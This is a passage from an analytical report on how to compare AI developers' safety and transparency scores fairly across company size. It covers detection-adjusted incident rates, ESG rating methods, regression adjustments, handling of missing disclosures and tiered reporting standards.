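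These calculations assume that both developers find all their incidents. Suppose instead that the small one detects 20% and the large one 60%. The small developer's 2 reported incidents then imply about 10 real ones, or 2.0 per million users. The large developer's 60 imply 100, or 0.33 per million. The estimated gap grows from a factor of two to a factor of six. If the detection rates were swapped, the estimates would be 0.67 for the small developer and 1.0 for the large one, reversing the order.

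The rates remain uncertain after correcting for detection. With detection rates of 20% and 60%, the small developer's interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 per million and the large one's from 0.25 to 0.43. If their true rates were equal, the small developer would report 2 or more of the 62 incidents about 5% of the time. This is better evidence of a difference than before the correction, but it still depends on two incidents and on estimated detection rates.

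Better monitoring can also make a developer look less safe from one year to the next. If the small developer raised its detection rate from 20% to 60% and nothing else changed, it would expect to report 6 incidents a year instead of 2.

### Funnel plots and shrinkage

Small developers tend to appear at both ends of a ranking by incident rate. At the combined rate of 62 incidents per 305 million users, or about 0.2 per million, a developer with 5 million users would average one incident a year. It would have none in more than a third of years, which would make its record look perfect. In other years it may have three, a rate of 0.6 per million, and rank last.

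Statisticians who compare hospitals deal with this by drawing a funnel plot, with size on the horizontal axis and the rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the group average, and curved limits above and below it show how far chance alone would usually move the rate of a member of that size. The limits narrow as size increases, like a funnel on its side. They are at about 0.15 and 0.25 per million for 300 million users, and at 0 and 0.6 for 5 million. Both developers in the example fall inside the limits, so chance could explain either result.

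With only a dozen AI developers, one very large company can largely determine the average. A point outside the limits does not necessarily mean poor safety, because better detection could also produce one.

Shrinkage goes further and replaces each rate with a compromise between a company's own record and the group average:

adjusted rate = *w* × own rate + (1 − *w*) × group average, where *w* = users ÷ (users + *k*)

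The constant *k* is the number of users at which a company's own record gets half the weight in its adjusted rate. Statisticians estimate *k* from how much true rates seem to vary between companies. If *k* is 20 million and the group average is 0.2 per million, the small developer's *w* is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2, and its adjusted rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24. If a developer of the same size had no incidents, its rate would rise from 0 to 0.16. The large developer's *w* is 0.94, so its own record would largely determine its adjusted rate, even if that record were far from the average.

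Shrinkage gives more accurate estimates on average, but it can hide a dangerous small company. It also assumes that the group average is a fair starting point. If small developers typically have 0.5 incidents per million users, the rate for the small developer in the example should move towards 0.5, which gives an adjusted rate of 0.48, twice the earlier estimate. A dozen developers are too few to estimate either *k* or a separate average for small companies with much confidence. For now, publishing the raw rate with its interval is safer than ranking companies by adjusted rates.

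### When not to divide

Some safety work costs about the same regardless of how many users a developer has. Suppose that a competent evaluation of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon costs $500,000. The large developer pays for one and spends 0.17 cents per user. The small developer spends only $50,000 on a superficial test, but this comes to 1 cent per user, six times as much. Ranking the two by spending per user would put the small developer first, even though its test is inadequate. It is more useful to check whether each developer has done a competent evaluation of each model that needs one, which doesn't require dividing by size.

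Dividing by the number of users is also misleading for dangers that do not depend on how many people use a model. One capable attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the attack would be just as serious if the developer also had 300 million harmless users.

The total also matters when harm does grow with use. In the example, the large developer has half the small one's reported rate but 30 times as many incidents. If it later halved its rate to 0.1 per million while growing to 1.2 billion users, it would have 120 incidents instead of 60, even though each user would be safer. The rate is more useful to someone choosing a chatbot, but a regulator deciding where inspectors could prevent the most harm needs the total.

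Developers should therefore publish both the incident count and the rate, together with the number of users, the period and an estimate of the share of incidents they detect. The large developer's entry would read: 60 detected incidents in a year, 300 million monthly users, 0.20 per million (95% interval 0.15 to 0.26), estimated detection 60%. A developer that regards its exact user number as a trade secret could publish a range instead. If the small developer disclosed only that it had between 5 and 10 million users, readers could still calculate a rate of 0.2 to 0.4 per million from its 2 incidents.

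## Adjusting scores for company size

Raters who want to allow for a company's size have to change the comparison or the score, because they cannot simply divide an index score by size. Some compare each company only with similar ones, and some give certain evidence less weight when a company is large. Researchers also estimate how much scores usually rise with size so that they can subtract it.

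### Peer groups and percentile ranks

Many ESG raters score a company against a peer group, a set of companies they consider comparable. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) bought Refinitiv in 2021 and still publishes scores under the old Refinitiv method. On environmental and social topics, LSEG (2026) ranks each company against others in its industry. On governance, it ranks the company against others incorporated in the same country. It then converts the rank into a percentile:

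percentile = (companies with a worse value + half of those with the same value, including the company itself) ÷ all companies with a value

A company that beats seven of its nine rivals and ties with none gets (7 + 0.5) ÷ 10, or 75%.

These groups adjust for industry and country, but an index could form groups by size in the same way. The table does this for the five largest corporate groups and five of the smaller developers in the 2025 transparency index:

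| Larger companies | Score | Percentile | Smaller companies | Score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 90 | Writer | 72 | 90 |
| Google | 41 | 70 | AI21 Labs | 66 | 70 |
| Amazon | 39 | 50 | DeepSeek | 32 | 50 |
| Meta | 31 | 30 | Mistral | 18 | 30 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 10 | Midjourney | 14 | 10 |

When scores are converted to percentiles within each size group, Google and AI21 Labs receive the same percentile, although AI21 Labs scored 25 points more. The average percentile in each group is always 50, so this method removes the whole average difference between large and small companies, including any part that reflects better safety practice.

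Percentiles in such small groups also depend heavily on which other companies are included. If the index had not covered IBM, Google would be first of four and its percentile would rise from 70 to 87.5 with no change in its own score. In a group of four without ties, the only possible percentiles are 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. Amazon is two points behind Google, so three more indicators would raise it by 25 percentile points. Companies gained almost ten points on average in 2025 just by replying to their provisional scores, so one round of replies could easily change a two-point gap.

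LSEG's newer scores award some points for doing better than peers, with a safeguard against small peer groups. According to its *ESG Scores and ESG Scores Plus scoring methodology* (2026), LSEG sets the threshold for those points within a group of similar industries only if at least ten companies report usable data. Otherwise it uses a global threshold. Dividing an index of 9 to 13 developers by size would leave at least one group with fewer than ten.

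New entrants can also change percentiles in large groups. A company that outscores five of its nine rivals has a percentile score of 55%. If the rater adds ten small companies that report almost nothing, the same company outscores 15 of 19 and rises to 77.5%. *Chasing ESG performance* (Benuzzi, Bax and colleagues, 2025) found that such entrants can inflate the scores of top-ranked companies in the Refinitiv data. In the three sectors it covered, companies' own disclosures accounted for less than 45% of the total variation in scores from 2012 to 2021.

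Raters also disagree about who a company's peers are. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the example of British American Tobacco, which Refinitiv compared with food and drink companies and MSCI with tobacco companies. S&P also used a tobacco group, but in 2014 it contained nine companies while MSCI's contained 36. In a simulation with Refinitiv and S&P data, differences in industry classification and peer groups explained about 30% of the disagreement between industry-level scores when the two raters measured the same things in nearly the same way. AI developers would be at least as hard to classify. Anthropic could be grouped with Google because of its models' capability, with Writer because it sells to businesses, or with neither.

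LSEG's newer scores rely mainly on fixed standards, such as whether more than half of a company's directors are independent. A company's result on such a standard does not change when others join the index. A-Team Insight's *LSEG Rebuilds ESG Scoring From Scratch* notes that someone still has to choose the thresholds. Fixed standards do not correct for size either, since a large company may find it easier to document that it meets them. LSEG will publish the old and new scores side by side until at least the end of 2027.

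### Weighting controversies by market value

Because large companies get more press coverage, Refinitiv introduced a correction that puts more weight on small companies' controversies, as Hedgeweek reported. LSEG still uses it in the older scores. It counts controversies on 23 topics, including tax fraud, privacy and customer safety, and multiplies each company's count by a weight:

| Market value | Weight per controversy |
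|---|---|
| 10 billion or more | 0.33 |
| 2 billion to just under 10 billion | 0.67 |
| Under 2 billion | 1 |

Three controversies at a large company therefore count as 0.99, almost the same as one at a small company.

LSEG illustrates the method with 22 water utilities. Two of them, one mid-sized and one small, had one controversy each, and the other 20 receive a controversy score of 100%. LSEG ranks the two only against each other, using weighted counts of 0.67 for the mid-sized company and 1 for the small one. The mid-sized company gets (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 75%, and the small one gets (0 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 25%.

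A company's controversy score affects its combined score only if it is lower than the ESG score, in which case LSEG averages the two. The small utility's score falls from 63.9 to 44.5, while the mid-sized one's stays at 41.5. If both had been in the same size class, their controversy scores would have tied at 50%, and the small utility would have ended at 57.0. The size weight therefore lowered its score by 12.5 points for a single controversy. The effect is this large because LSEG applies a percentile rank to a group of only two companies.

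The size classes also create sudden jumps. A company that grows from 9.9 billion to 10.1 billion sees the weight of each controversy halve. For its newer scores, LSEG (2026) replaced the classes with a continuous formula, where *A* is a constant:

corrected score = *A* × (average controversy score + 1) ÷ (market value)^0.2117

The formula divides the bracket by a number that is about 1.63 times as large (10^0.2117) for a company worth ten times as much, and 2.65 times as large for one worth a hundred times as much. The same growth from 9.9 to 10.1 billion now changes the result by less than half a percent. LSEG estimated the exponent by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of companies' controversy scores and market values. It chose the formula so that the corrected scores would be unrelated to market value.

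Removing the whole effect of company size goes too far if large companies also do more harm. If a company ten times as large has 20% more misconduct, and journalists report its misconduct 36% more often, its figure will be 1.63 times as high (1.2 × 1.36). The formula divides by the full 1.63, but a fair correction would divide by only 1.36, the part due to reporting.

The older weights would do little to adjust for size among AI developers, because a developer valued at $12 billion and one valued at $2 trillion would both count as large and get the same weight. The newer formula would divide the larger developer's figure by a number about three times as large. However, LSEG estimated the formula on companies from many industries, and attention to an AI developer probably depends more on how many people use its chatbot than on its valuation.

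The weights also don't fix the main problem, because they apply only to controversies, which LSEG leaves out of its basic ESG score. According to Mirova's *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, Dobrick and colleagues found that ESG scores still rose by an average of 5.8 points for each one-unit increase in their measures of company size, up from 3.5 in 2019. They proposed a correction factor that investors could apply to the scores.

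### Subtracting the score that size predicts

A regression corrects the whole score at once. The rater fits a line through the scores of all the companies:

score = *a* + *b* · log(size) + residual

The logarithm is to base 10, so scores rise by an average of *b* points when size grows tenfold. A company's residual is its actual score minus the score the line predicts from its size. Ranking companies by their residuals shows which ones score well or badly for their size.

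For example, let *a* be 5, *b* be 15 and size be yearly revenue in millions of dollars. For a developer with revenue of $1 billion, the logarithm of size is 3 and the predicted score is 50 (5 + 15 × 3). A developer with revenue of $10 billion has a predicted score of 65. If the smaller developer scores 53 and the larger one 65, their residuals are 3 and 0, and the smaller one ranks first despite its lower score.

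Whether this is fair depends on where the 15 points come from. In the next table, each tenfold rise in revenue adds 5 points of real safety practice and 10 points of capacity to report:

| | Revenue $1 billion | Revenue $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Points from practice | 30 | 35 |
| Points from reporting capacity | 20 | 30 |
| Score | 50 | 65 |
| Score predicted from size | 50 | 65 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 |
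| Score after removing only the reporting advantage | 50 | 55 |

The regression removes all 15 points and ranks the two developers equal. A correct adjustment would remove only 10, leaving the larger developer 5 points ahead. The regression therefore over-corrects, in effect giving the smaller developer 5 points for practices it lacks. The over-correction grows with the difference in size and reaches 10 points when one developer's revenue is a hundred times the other's.

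Over-correction can also reverse the developers' order. If the smaller developer had 33 points from practice instead of 30, it would score 53 and have a residual of 3. It would then rank above the larger developer, even though the larger developer has 35 points from practice.

Data on more companies would make the estimate of *b* more precise but would not show how to split it.

### Separating reporting capacity from practice

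A rater can try to measure reporting capacity directly and add it to the regression:

score = *a* + *b* · log(size) + *c* · (reporting capacity) + residual

A rater could measure capacity by counting the employees who write safety documents and answer questionnaires. Suppose the larger developer has eight such employees, the smaller one has three, and *c* is 2 points per employee. The rater subtracts 16 points from the larger developer's 65 and 6 from the smaller one's 50, which leaves 49 and 44. The 5-point difference in practice remains because the rater has not subtracted *b*.

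*The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, a 2020 study of ASSET4 ratings, measured companies' size and reporting resources separately. The ratings were positively correlated with both, and with the amount of data available on a company.

To estimate *c*, however, a rater needs companies of similar size with different reporting capacity. If size and capacity have a correlation of 0.9, the interval on either coefficient is about 2.3 times as wide as if they were unrelated. As in the ESG studies, a crude measure of capacity leaves part of the reporting advantage in the score, and subtracting capacity's whole effect could remove some credit for real safety practice, because employees who document safety work may also improve it.

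Another way to adjust for size is to use an outcome that outsiders measure, such as how often independent testers get past a model's safeguards. Suppose developers with ten times the revenue do 5 points better on such a test, and the test uses the same scale as the practice points in the index. Then about 5 points of the 15-point gap in index scores reflect practice, and the other 10 come from reporting capacity or visibility. The requirement for a common scale is hard to meet. Outside tests also cover only what testers can reach, so they can show whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request but not whether the company controls its employees' access to unreleased models.

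### Estimating the size effect from 9 to 13 developers

The effect of company size on AI developers' scores is too uncertain to subtract from those scores. The estimates below use published index scores and rough revenues, since several of these companies do not publish revenue figures. They assume yearly revenue of $100 billion for Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM and Meta, $10 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, $1 billion for xAI and $100 million for the rest. The safety index scores are converted to a 100-point scale.

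| Scores used | *b* (points per tenfold rise in revenue) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, all 13 | 2.5 | −8.9 to 13.9 |
| Transparency index without IBM | −1.3 | −10.7 to 8.1 |
| Transparency index without Writer | 5.3 | −6.0 to 16.6 |
| Safety index, all 9 | 8.6 | −2.0 to 19.3 |

In the first row, correcting for size would add 7.5 points to the score of a developer with $100 million in revenue relative to one with $100 billion, because their revenues are three factors of ten apart. But the interval runs from adding about 42 points to subtracting 27. Better revenue figures would not narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from variation in scores among companies of the same size. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side of the estimate would require data from roughly 150 developers.

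Including or excluding IBM can reverse the adjustment. With IBM included, larger companies score slightly higher, so the adjustment favours small ones and DeepSeek moves ahead of Amazon and OpenAI. Without IBM, scores fall as company size rises, and DeepSeek drops back behind both.

The safety index shows a stronger association with size, but the estimate depends on which year's revenue is used. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so much that their 2026 revenue is closer to $100 billion than to $10 billion on a logarithmic scale. Moving them up one class raises *b* to 10.2 and changes the interval to 2.5 to 17.8, which no longer includes zero. Even then, a rater could not use the slope to decide how much to subtract, because it may partly reflect practice or capability. Nine companies are too few to add reporting capacity to the regression.

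### Whether to adjust at all

The argument for leaving scores unadjusted is that a weak safeguard on a dangerous model puts people at the same risk whether the developer has 50 employees or 50,000. A residual measures how well a company does for its size. The two developers in the over-correction example have the same residual, but a customer or regulator who wants to know which one takes more care needs their unadjusted scores of 30 and 35.

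A company's adjusted score also falls as the company grows if its practices and disclosures stay the same. With a *b* of 15, the 14-fold rise in Anthropic's revenue in the year to mid-2026 would by itself have cut its adjusted score by 17 points.

Supporters of adjustment reply that the unadjusted score may largely measure paperwork rather than risk, and that large companies can afford to produce more paperwork. LSEG itself observes that large companies now devote substantial resources to adjusting policies and disclosures "to earn and retain favourable sustainability assessments".

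Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024), in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, studied what 6,149 companies did after April 2020, when Refinitiv stopped giving half marks for missing data. Among companies that lost more than 10 points, the share that had published a sustainability report rose from 40% before the change to over 80% two years later, and the share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. Companies that extended their reporting soon recovered much of what they had lost, and their scores from another rater, S&P Global, also improved.

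The same change raised the scores of many companies with high carbon emissions, because they already reported thoroughly. This supports the paperwork argument, but reporting was already increasing before the change, so Kiesel and Schnitzler do not claim that the new method caused the rise. Some of the high-emission companies also later reduced their emissions relative to their size, so good reporting can accompany real improvement.

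A rater can accept both the argument about public risk and the argument about paperwork by adjusting scores for differences in documentation but not for differences in practice. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how much of an AI developer's score comes from documentation, so an index should publish unadjusted scores and list each company's size beside them. It should also publish a separate score for the indicators that outsiders can test. If a small developer is 15 points behind on the full index but only 5 behind on those indicators, paperwork is a plausible explanation for much of the gap. If it is 15 points behind on both, its size does not excuse the gap.

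## Treating missing answers and absent companies

An adjustment for company size starts from a score, which depends on what the assessor assumes about missing information. In the 2025 transparency index, the 13 scored companies earned 529 of 1,300 possible points, so 771 indicators earned nothing. The index team contacted ten more companies that have no score.

### Five reasons for a blank

A developer may have no answer recorded for an indicator because:

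- it has not done what the question asks about, such as testing a model for risks before release;
- it has done it but has not published it;
- the question does not apply, as when a developer that licenses no training data is asked what it paid for licences;
- it does not know the answer, for example because its cloud provider holds the electricity figures;
- it has published the answer, but the assessor did not find it.

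Scoring every blank as zero treats these cases alike. Suppose two developers each have ten recorded answers to 20 questions, and their blanks have different causes:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recorded | 10 | 10 |
| Not done | 10 | 1 |
| Done but unpublished | 0 | 3 |
| Not applicable | 0 | 2 |
| Held by another company | 0 | 1 |
| Published but not found | 0 | 3 |

Both score 50%. If the assessor knew the reasons, A would stay at 50%. B would gain three points for the published answers and one for naming the company that holds the missing figure. Removing the two irrelevant questions would then bring its score to 14 out of 18, or 78%. An index of disclosure can fairly give B no points for the three unpublished items, but that score is not evidence about B's safety practice.

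Companies often have an answer that they haven't published. For the first transparency index, in 2023, the team relied on what companies had already made public. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports, and they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, according to Wan and colleagues. Several disclosed how much computing power they had used, which they had known all along. Others explained that they used no human labour to create training data, so questions about those workers' pay did not apply.

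ESG researchers also fill blanks with zeros, as *Identifying Risk Variables From Raw ESG Data Using Its Hierarchical Structure* (2025) does for every missing yes/no item. A company with an environmental policy would probably publicise it, so a blank on policies becomes "no policy". Journalists would probably report a scandal, so a blank on controversies becomes "no incident". Both inferences are weaker for small companies, because they have fewer staff to publicise policies and journalists cover them less. The zeros can make a small company's policies look worse than they are and its incident record look better than it is.

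Funken (2022), in *Theory and Empirical Evidence on the Accuracy of ESG Metrics*, examined Refinitiv scores for up to 11,792 companies. He found that Refinitiv added to the advantage of large companies by treating unreported data as the worst possible performance. By his estimate, biases from size and transparency affected at least 75.1% of yearly scores. When he also adjusted for the part of these biases that came from Refinitiv's method, the scores better indicated which companies would have controversies.

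### Recording the reason

Coding each kind of missing answer separately is the remedy that requires the fewest assumptions. Wan and colleagues already treat one kind separately by giving the point to a developer that names the company holding the information. They generally also award the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the developer says so clearly. IBM and Writer stated that they lack information about how their business customers use their models. They scored 80% and 100% on usage data, where the average was 25%, and the first rule probably helped. One drawback of that rule is that a developer can keep earning the point without ever asking its supplier for the figure.

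Some companies' replies could almost be coded as "unpublished". Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the answer for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27. For each company, these replies cover roughly half of the indicators on which it earned no point. "Proprietary" implies that the information exists, while "not publicly disclosed" leaves open whether the company ever did the work. A questionnaire should therefore make companies choose between "not done" and "done but not published".

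Questions that are irrelevant to a developer should be excluded from its total. In one set of ESG data, companies had values for 81.1% of the variables on average, ranging from 76.2% in finance to 88.4% in consumer staples. *Applying separative non-negative matrix factorization to extra-financial data* (2022) notes that some criteria are relevant only to a particular industry. The assessor should use a published rule to decide which questions apply, because developers could otherwise declare awkward ones irrelevant.

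Codes for missing answers work with any number of companies, but they depend on developers answering honestly. A developer that admits it ran no test gets the same zero as one that says nothing, so it has little reason to be open. An index could publish the number of unexplained blanks beside each score so that readers can more easily see when a developer hasn't answered.

### Using AI agents to find published answers

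If an answer is blank because the assessor missed something, only a better search can fill it. For the six companies without reports of their own, Wan and colleagues also searched with an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4. They gave it the definition and scoring notes for each indicator. It could run up to ten searches per indicator, restricted to the company's own pages, and read the PDFs it found. It returned its evidence and a provisional yes/no score. The researchers compared that evidence with what they had found themselves and made all the scoring decisions.

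The agent found more than the human team overall, but the balance varied by topic. The table counts the indicators on which each found information that the other had missed:

| Average indicators per company | Agent found more | People found more |
|---|---|---|
| How the company builds the model | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| The model itself | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| How people use the model | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| All topics | 13.0 | 8.0 |

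Wan and colleagues suggest that facts about building a model, on which people did better, tend to sit in a few technical documents that require close reading, while facts about use are scattered over many pages. The agent did better than the human team for five of the six companies and tied with it on Alibaba, at 16 indicators each.

Extra information did not always add a point, but the test still supports using both kinds of search. The method works equally well for any number of developers.

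Comparing a search by people with a search by an agent also gives a rough estimate of how many indicators both missed. Suppose both found information on 30 of a company's indicators, one alone found it on 13 more, and the other alone found it on 8 more. If the searches were independent, the estimate would be 13 × 8 ÷ 30, or about 3.5 missed indicators. The true number would probably be higher, because material that is hard for people to find is often hard for an agent to find too.

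### Filling the gap with an estimate

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate. The simplest version uses the average of the companies that did answer. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which compares countries, describes a more careful procedure for a set of 15 indicators. The procedure first uses an earlier figure from the same source. If there is none, it uses the average of countries in the same region and income group, widening the region if necessary. Each indicator covers 96.4% of countries on average before imputation, so a poor estimate has limited effect. By contrast, 59% of indicators in the 2025 transparency index earned no point.

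More elaborate methods predict each missing value from the other data. *Multiple imputation* does this several times, so the spread of the predictions shows how uncertain they are. *Modeling Firm-Level ESG-Sentiment Interactions in Stock Returns* (2025) uses it for 16 companies, but notes that it assumes the data are "missing at random". Under this assumption, whether a value is missing may depend on things the researcher can see, such as industry or size, but not on the missing value itself. A developer that hides a test result because it is bad breaks this assumption.

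Carbon data show how large the errors can be. About 11,000 of a typical 15,000 companies that investors follow did not report their emissions in 2021, according to Assael, Heurtebize and colleagues (2022), in *Greenhouse gases emissions*. Data providers fill the gap with estimates, often based on a company's industry, revenue and number of employees. The researchers took companies that reported for the first time in 2020 and compared the reported direct emissions with earlier estimates:

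| Source of the estimate | Error (powers of ten) | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Assael and colleagues' model | 0.828 | 6.7 |
| MSCI | 0.882 | 7.6 |
| Bloomberg | 0.948 | 8.9 |
| Trucost | 1.033 | 10.8 |
| CDP | 1.222 | 16.7 |

An error of MSCI's size would turn emissions of 1 million tonnes into an estimate of about 130,000 tonnes or 7.6 million. The measure gives extra weight to large errors, so many estimates were closer than this. The estimates were also for 2018 or 2019, and some companies' emissions will have changed by 2020. The researchers were testing their own model against competitors, although their model also did better when the models were compared on the same companies.

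The model's error was a factor of 3.8 for companies whose reports had been withheld from it, smaller than its error for new reporters. Older data may explain part of the difference, but new reporters may also differ from companies that had reported before. The model was generally more accurate for companies with high revenue, perhaps because it had learned mostly from large ones. Imputation can therefore be least reliable for small companies, where it is most needed.

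Researchers can make such tests more realistic by copying real gaps in the data. *Estimation of Corporate Greenhouse Gas Emissions via Machine Learning* (2021) deleted some of the data on companies that disclose emissions to match the gaps found among companies that do not. This reproduces the missing inputs, but not any difference in emissions between the two groups. The study's simple baseline was an industry average, which switched to a broader industry if there were fewer than 50 data points. AI developers would not reach that threshold even as a single group.

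A developer's earlier score is a poor substitute for a missing one. For eight companies in both the 2024 and 2025 transparency indices, the two scores differed by an average of 17.5 points. Estimating each company's 2025 score from the average of the other 12 companies that year would have given an average error of 17.7 points, so using a company's own earlier score was barely more accurate. The many new indicators explain some of the error. With about twenty developers, imputation can fill an occasional gap in a factual series but cannot supply a credible safety score.

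### Giving more weight to companies like the absent ones

Inverse-probability weighting leaves the absent companies' scores blank and makes similar respondents count for more. Each respondent's score gets a weight of 1 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the probability that a company of its kind would respond.

Suppose an index invites ten large developers and ten small ones. Eight large ones respond and average 60 points, while two small ones respond and average 40. The plain average of the ten scores is 56. Weighting by the inverse of each group's response rate gives each large respondent a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and each small one a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. The weighted average is 50, which is correct if the two small respondents are typical of all ten small developers.

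The overall average therefore depends heavily on these two companies. If one of them scored 20 points higher, the average would rise by 5 points, compared with 1.25 for the same change at a large developer. The ten weighted scores are also only about as precise as 6.4 equally weighted ones.

Weighting companies by the inverse of their estimated response probability does not work for some groups in the real data. All seven companies that wrote reports for the 2025 transparency index had also written one in 2024. The estimated probability that a newcomer would respond is therefore zero, which makes its weight, 1 ÷ 0, undefined.

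A rater could instead weight all 13 scored companies by country. Two of the five Chinese companies contacted have scores, which average 29. Of the 17 other contacted companies whose names are public, 11 have scores, which average 42.8. Weighting each group's average by the group's full size gives 39.7, close to the unweighted 40.7. This small change is not reassuring, because the method assumes that Baidu, 01.AI and Zhipu AI would score like Alibaba and DeepSeek.

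### Modelling the decision to report

Weighting fails if companies stay silent because of something the rater cannot see, such as poor test results. In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed a model for this problem, with one equation for the decision to report and another for the score:

a company reports if *γz* + *u* > 0

score = *βx* + *ε*

Here *z* stands for the known features that affect reporting and *x* for those that affect the score. The terms *u* and *ε* cover everything else, and the model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution. If companies with unusually good safety are also unusually willing to report, *u* and *ε* have a positive correlation, *ρ*. The average score among companies that report is then

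*βx* + *ρσ* × φ(*γz*) ÷ Φ(*γz*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of *ε*, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the probability of reporting. Researchers first estimate that probability for every company, including the silent ones. They then calculate the ratio φ ÷ Φ for each company that reports and add it to the regression for the score.

Suppose *ρσ* is 10 points. Companies with a 50% chance of reporting have a ratio of 0.80, so those that do report score an average of 8 points more than all companies with the same features. At a 90% chance, the ratio is about 0.2 and the advantage is about 2 points. If small developers report less often, those that do report are less typical of their group, so the model subtracts more from their scores.

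*z* needs to include a variable that affects reporting but not safety, so that this correction can be separated from the effect of size. Without one, the ratio depends only on features already in the score equation and differs from them only by its slight curvature, so the result depends on the assumption of a normal distribution. The number of policy staff would not qualify, since a company that can afford more of them can also afford more safety work. Follow-up phone calls to randomly chosen companies might qualify, because a call may persuade a company to take part but does not make its models safer.

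Even with such calls, about twenty developers and seven reports are too few to estimate what drives reporting, what drives safety and how the unseen causes of the two are related. The model could be useful for thousands of companies in an ESG database, but for AI developers the result would mostly reflect its assumptions.

### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski suggested working out what can be concluded from the data without assuming anything about the missing values. The 13 scored companies in the transparency index have 529 points in total. If the ten unscored companies had all received 0, the average for all 23 would be 529 ÷ 23, or 23.0. If they had all received 100, it would be (529 + 1,000) ÷ 23, or 66.5. The true average must lie between 23.0 and 66.5 if the 13 published scores are correct.

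The width of this interval depends only on the share of companies without a score (10 ÷ 23 × 100 = 43.5 points), so the method works as well with 23 companies as with 23,000. It is not a confidence interval, and no value inside it is more likely than another.

Bounds can also show that a comparison has no answer yet. Of the 22 contacted companies whose names are public, 11 are established firms and 11 are start-ups. The average is between 22.4 and 67.8 for the established firms and between 25.7 and 62.1 for the start-ups, so the established firms could be up to 42 points ahead or 40 points behind.

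Among all 23 companies, between 17% (the four already known) and 61% (14 companies) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. The share that ran such tests, whether or not they published the results, has a wider range, from 17% to 100%, because the nine scored companies that did not meet the indicator may also have tested.

### Narrowing the range

A rater can narrow the range for the average score by adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see what each contributes:

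| Assumption about the ten unscored companies | Average for all 23 |
|---|---|
| Each would score between 0 and 100 | 23.0 to 66.5 |
| Each would score between 14 and 95, the lowest and highest scores in 2025 | 29.1 to 64.3 |
| Their average would not exceed that of the companies that wrote reports (54.1) | 23.0 to 46.5 |
| Their average would not exceed that of the six other companies that sent no report (25.0) | 23.0 to 33.9 |

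Some evidence supports the third row, since the companies that wrote reports were already somewhat more open than the others. The fourth row is more doubtful, because the index team chose those six companies for their importance, and one of them, Anthropic, scored 46.

Old scores do little to narrow the range of possible scores for absent companies. The 2023 index included Stability AI and Cohere, and Cohere scored close to that year's average of 37. But AI21 Labs rose by 41 points between 2023 and 2025. If Cohere's score could have moved as far in either direction, its 2025 score could be anything from 0 to about 78. Using that range instead of 0 to 100 would lower the upper limit on the average for all 23 companies by only about one point.

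Scoring more companies narrows the range much faster, by 4.3 points per company. The index team could score the ten from public documents, as it did for the six others that sent no report, and use an agent to reduce the work. That would replace the range with a single average, although the ten would lack the points that companies can gain by writing their own reports.

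## Asking different things of small and large developers

The corrections described so far are applied after companies have answered, or failed to answer, the same questions. Under tiered reporting, whoever writes the rules decides in advance to ask small companies fewer questions. In the earlier example, a safety report costing $400,000 paid off only for developers with revenue above $2 billion. If a short report cost $50,000 and brought half the benefit, or 0.01% of revenue, it would pay off for developers with revenue above $500 million, so more developers would have a reason to publish one.

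### Full and short standards in Europe

Under European Union law, large companies follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, whose first version, from 2023, contained more than a thousand data points. Small and medium-sized companies can use a voluntary standard called VSME, which the European Commission recommended in July 2025. Its basic module has 11 disclosures, including energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, workplace accidents and fines for corruption. A company whose bank or customers want more can add the comprehensive module, which has nine further disclosures, including climate targets and human rights policies.

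VSME also limits what large companies may demand from their suppliers. Large companies report on their suppliers as well as themselves, so a small supplier may receive a different questionnaire from every customer. Under the EU's revised rules, a supplier with up to 1,000 employees can refuse questions that go beyond the voluntary standard if the customer wants the answers for its own sustainability report.

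Small AI developers may face similar requests. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects that many companies not covered by New York's law on advanced AI will still feel its effects when customers vet their suppliers. If ten customers each send a start-up 200 questions, it has 2,000 to answer. A standard questionnaire with a capped number of questions could reduce these to one set. The cap would need an exception for dangerous capabilities. A bank has as much reason to ask whether attackers can hijack a model when it buys from a five-person company as when it buys from Google.

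The EU's 2022 directive was to require reports from companies that met two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover and more than €25 million in assets. In February 2026 the EU limited the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. A company with 600 employees can now choose whether to report, and those that do are probably better than average. A limit based on employees would suit AI developers badly, because Anthropic would still have had fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024.

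CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies, introduced a shorter questionnaire for small and medium-sized companies in 2024 and scores it by a separate method. This spares small companies irrelevant work, but readers have to check which questionnaire each company answered before comparing their grades.

### Materiality

A second way to shorten a report is to leave out topics that don't matter for the company's business, under the principle of materiality. In the EU's full standards, a topic is material if the company has significant effects on people or the environment in that area, or if the topic could significantly affect the company's finances. A shipping company must therefore report on marine pollution even if an office software company of the same size can leave it out.

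Companies usually judge for themselves what is material, so one with an embarrassing problem may decide that it is immaterial. The SASB standards, which many companies use for reports to investors, leave less room for this because they list the topics likely to matter in each of 77 industries. Under VSME, small companies answer the questions that apply to them and do not need a formal assessment of materiality.

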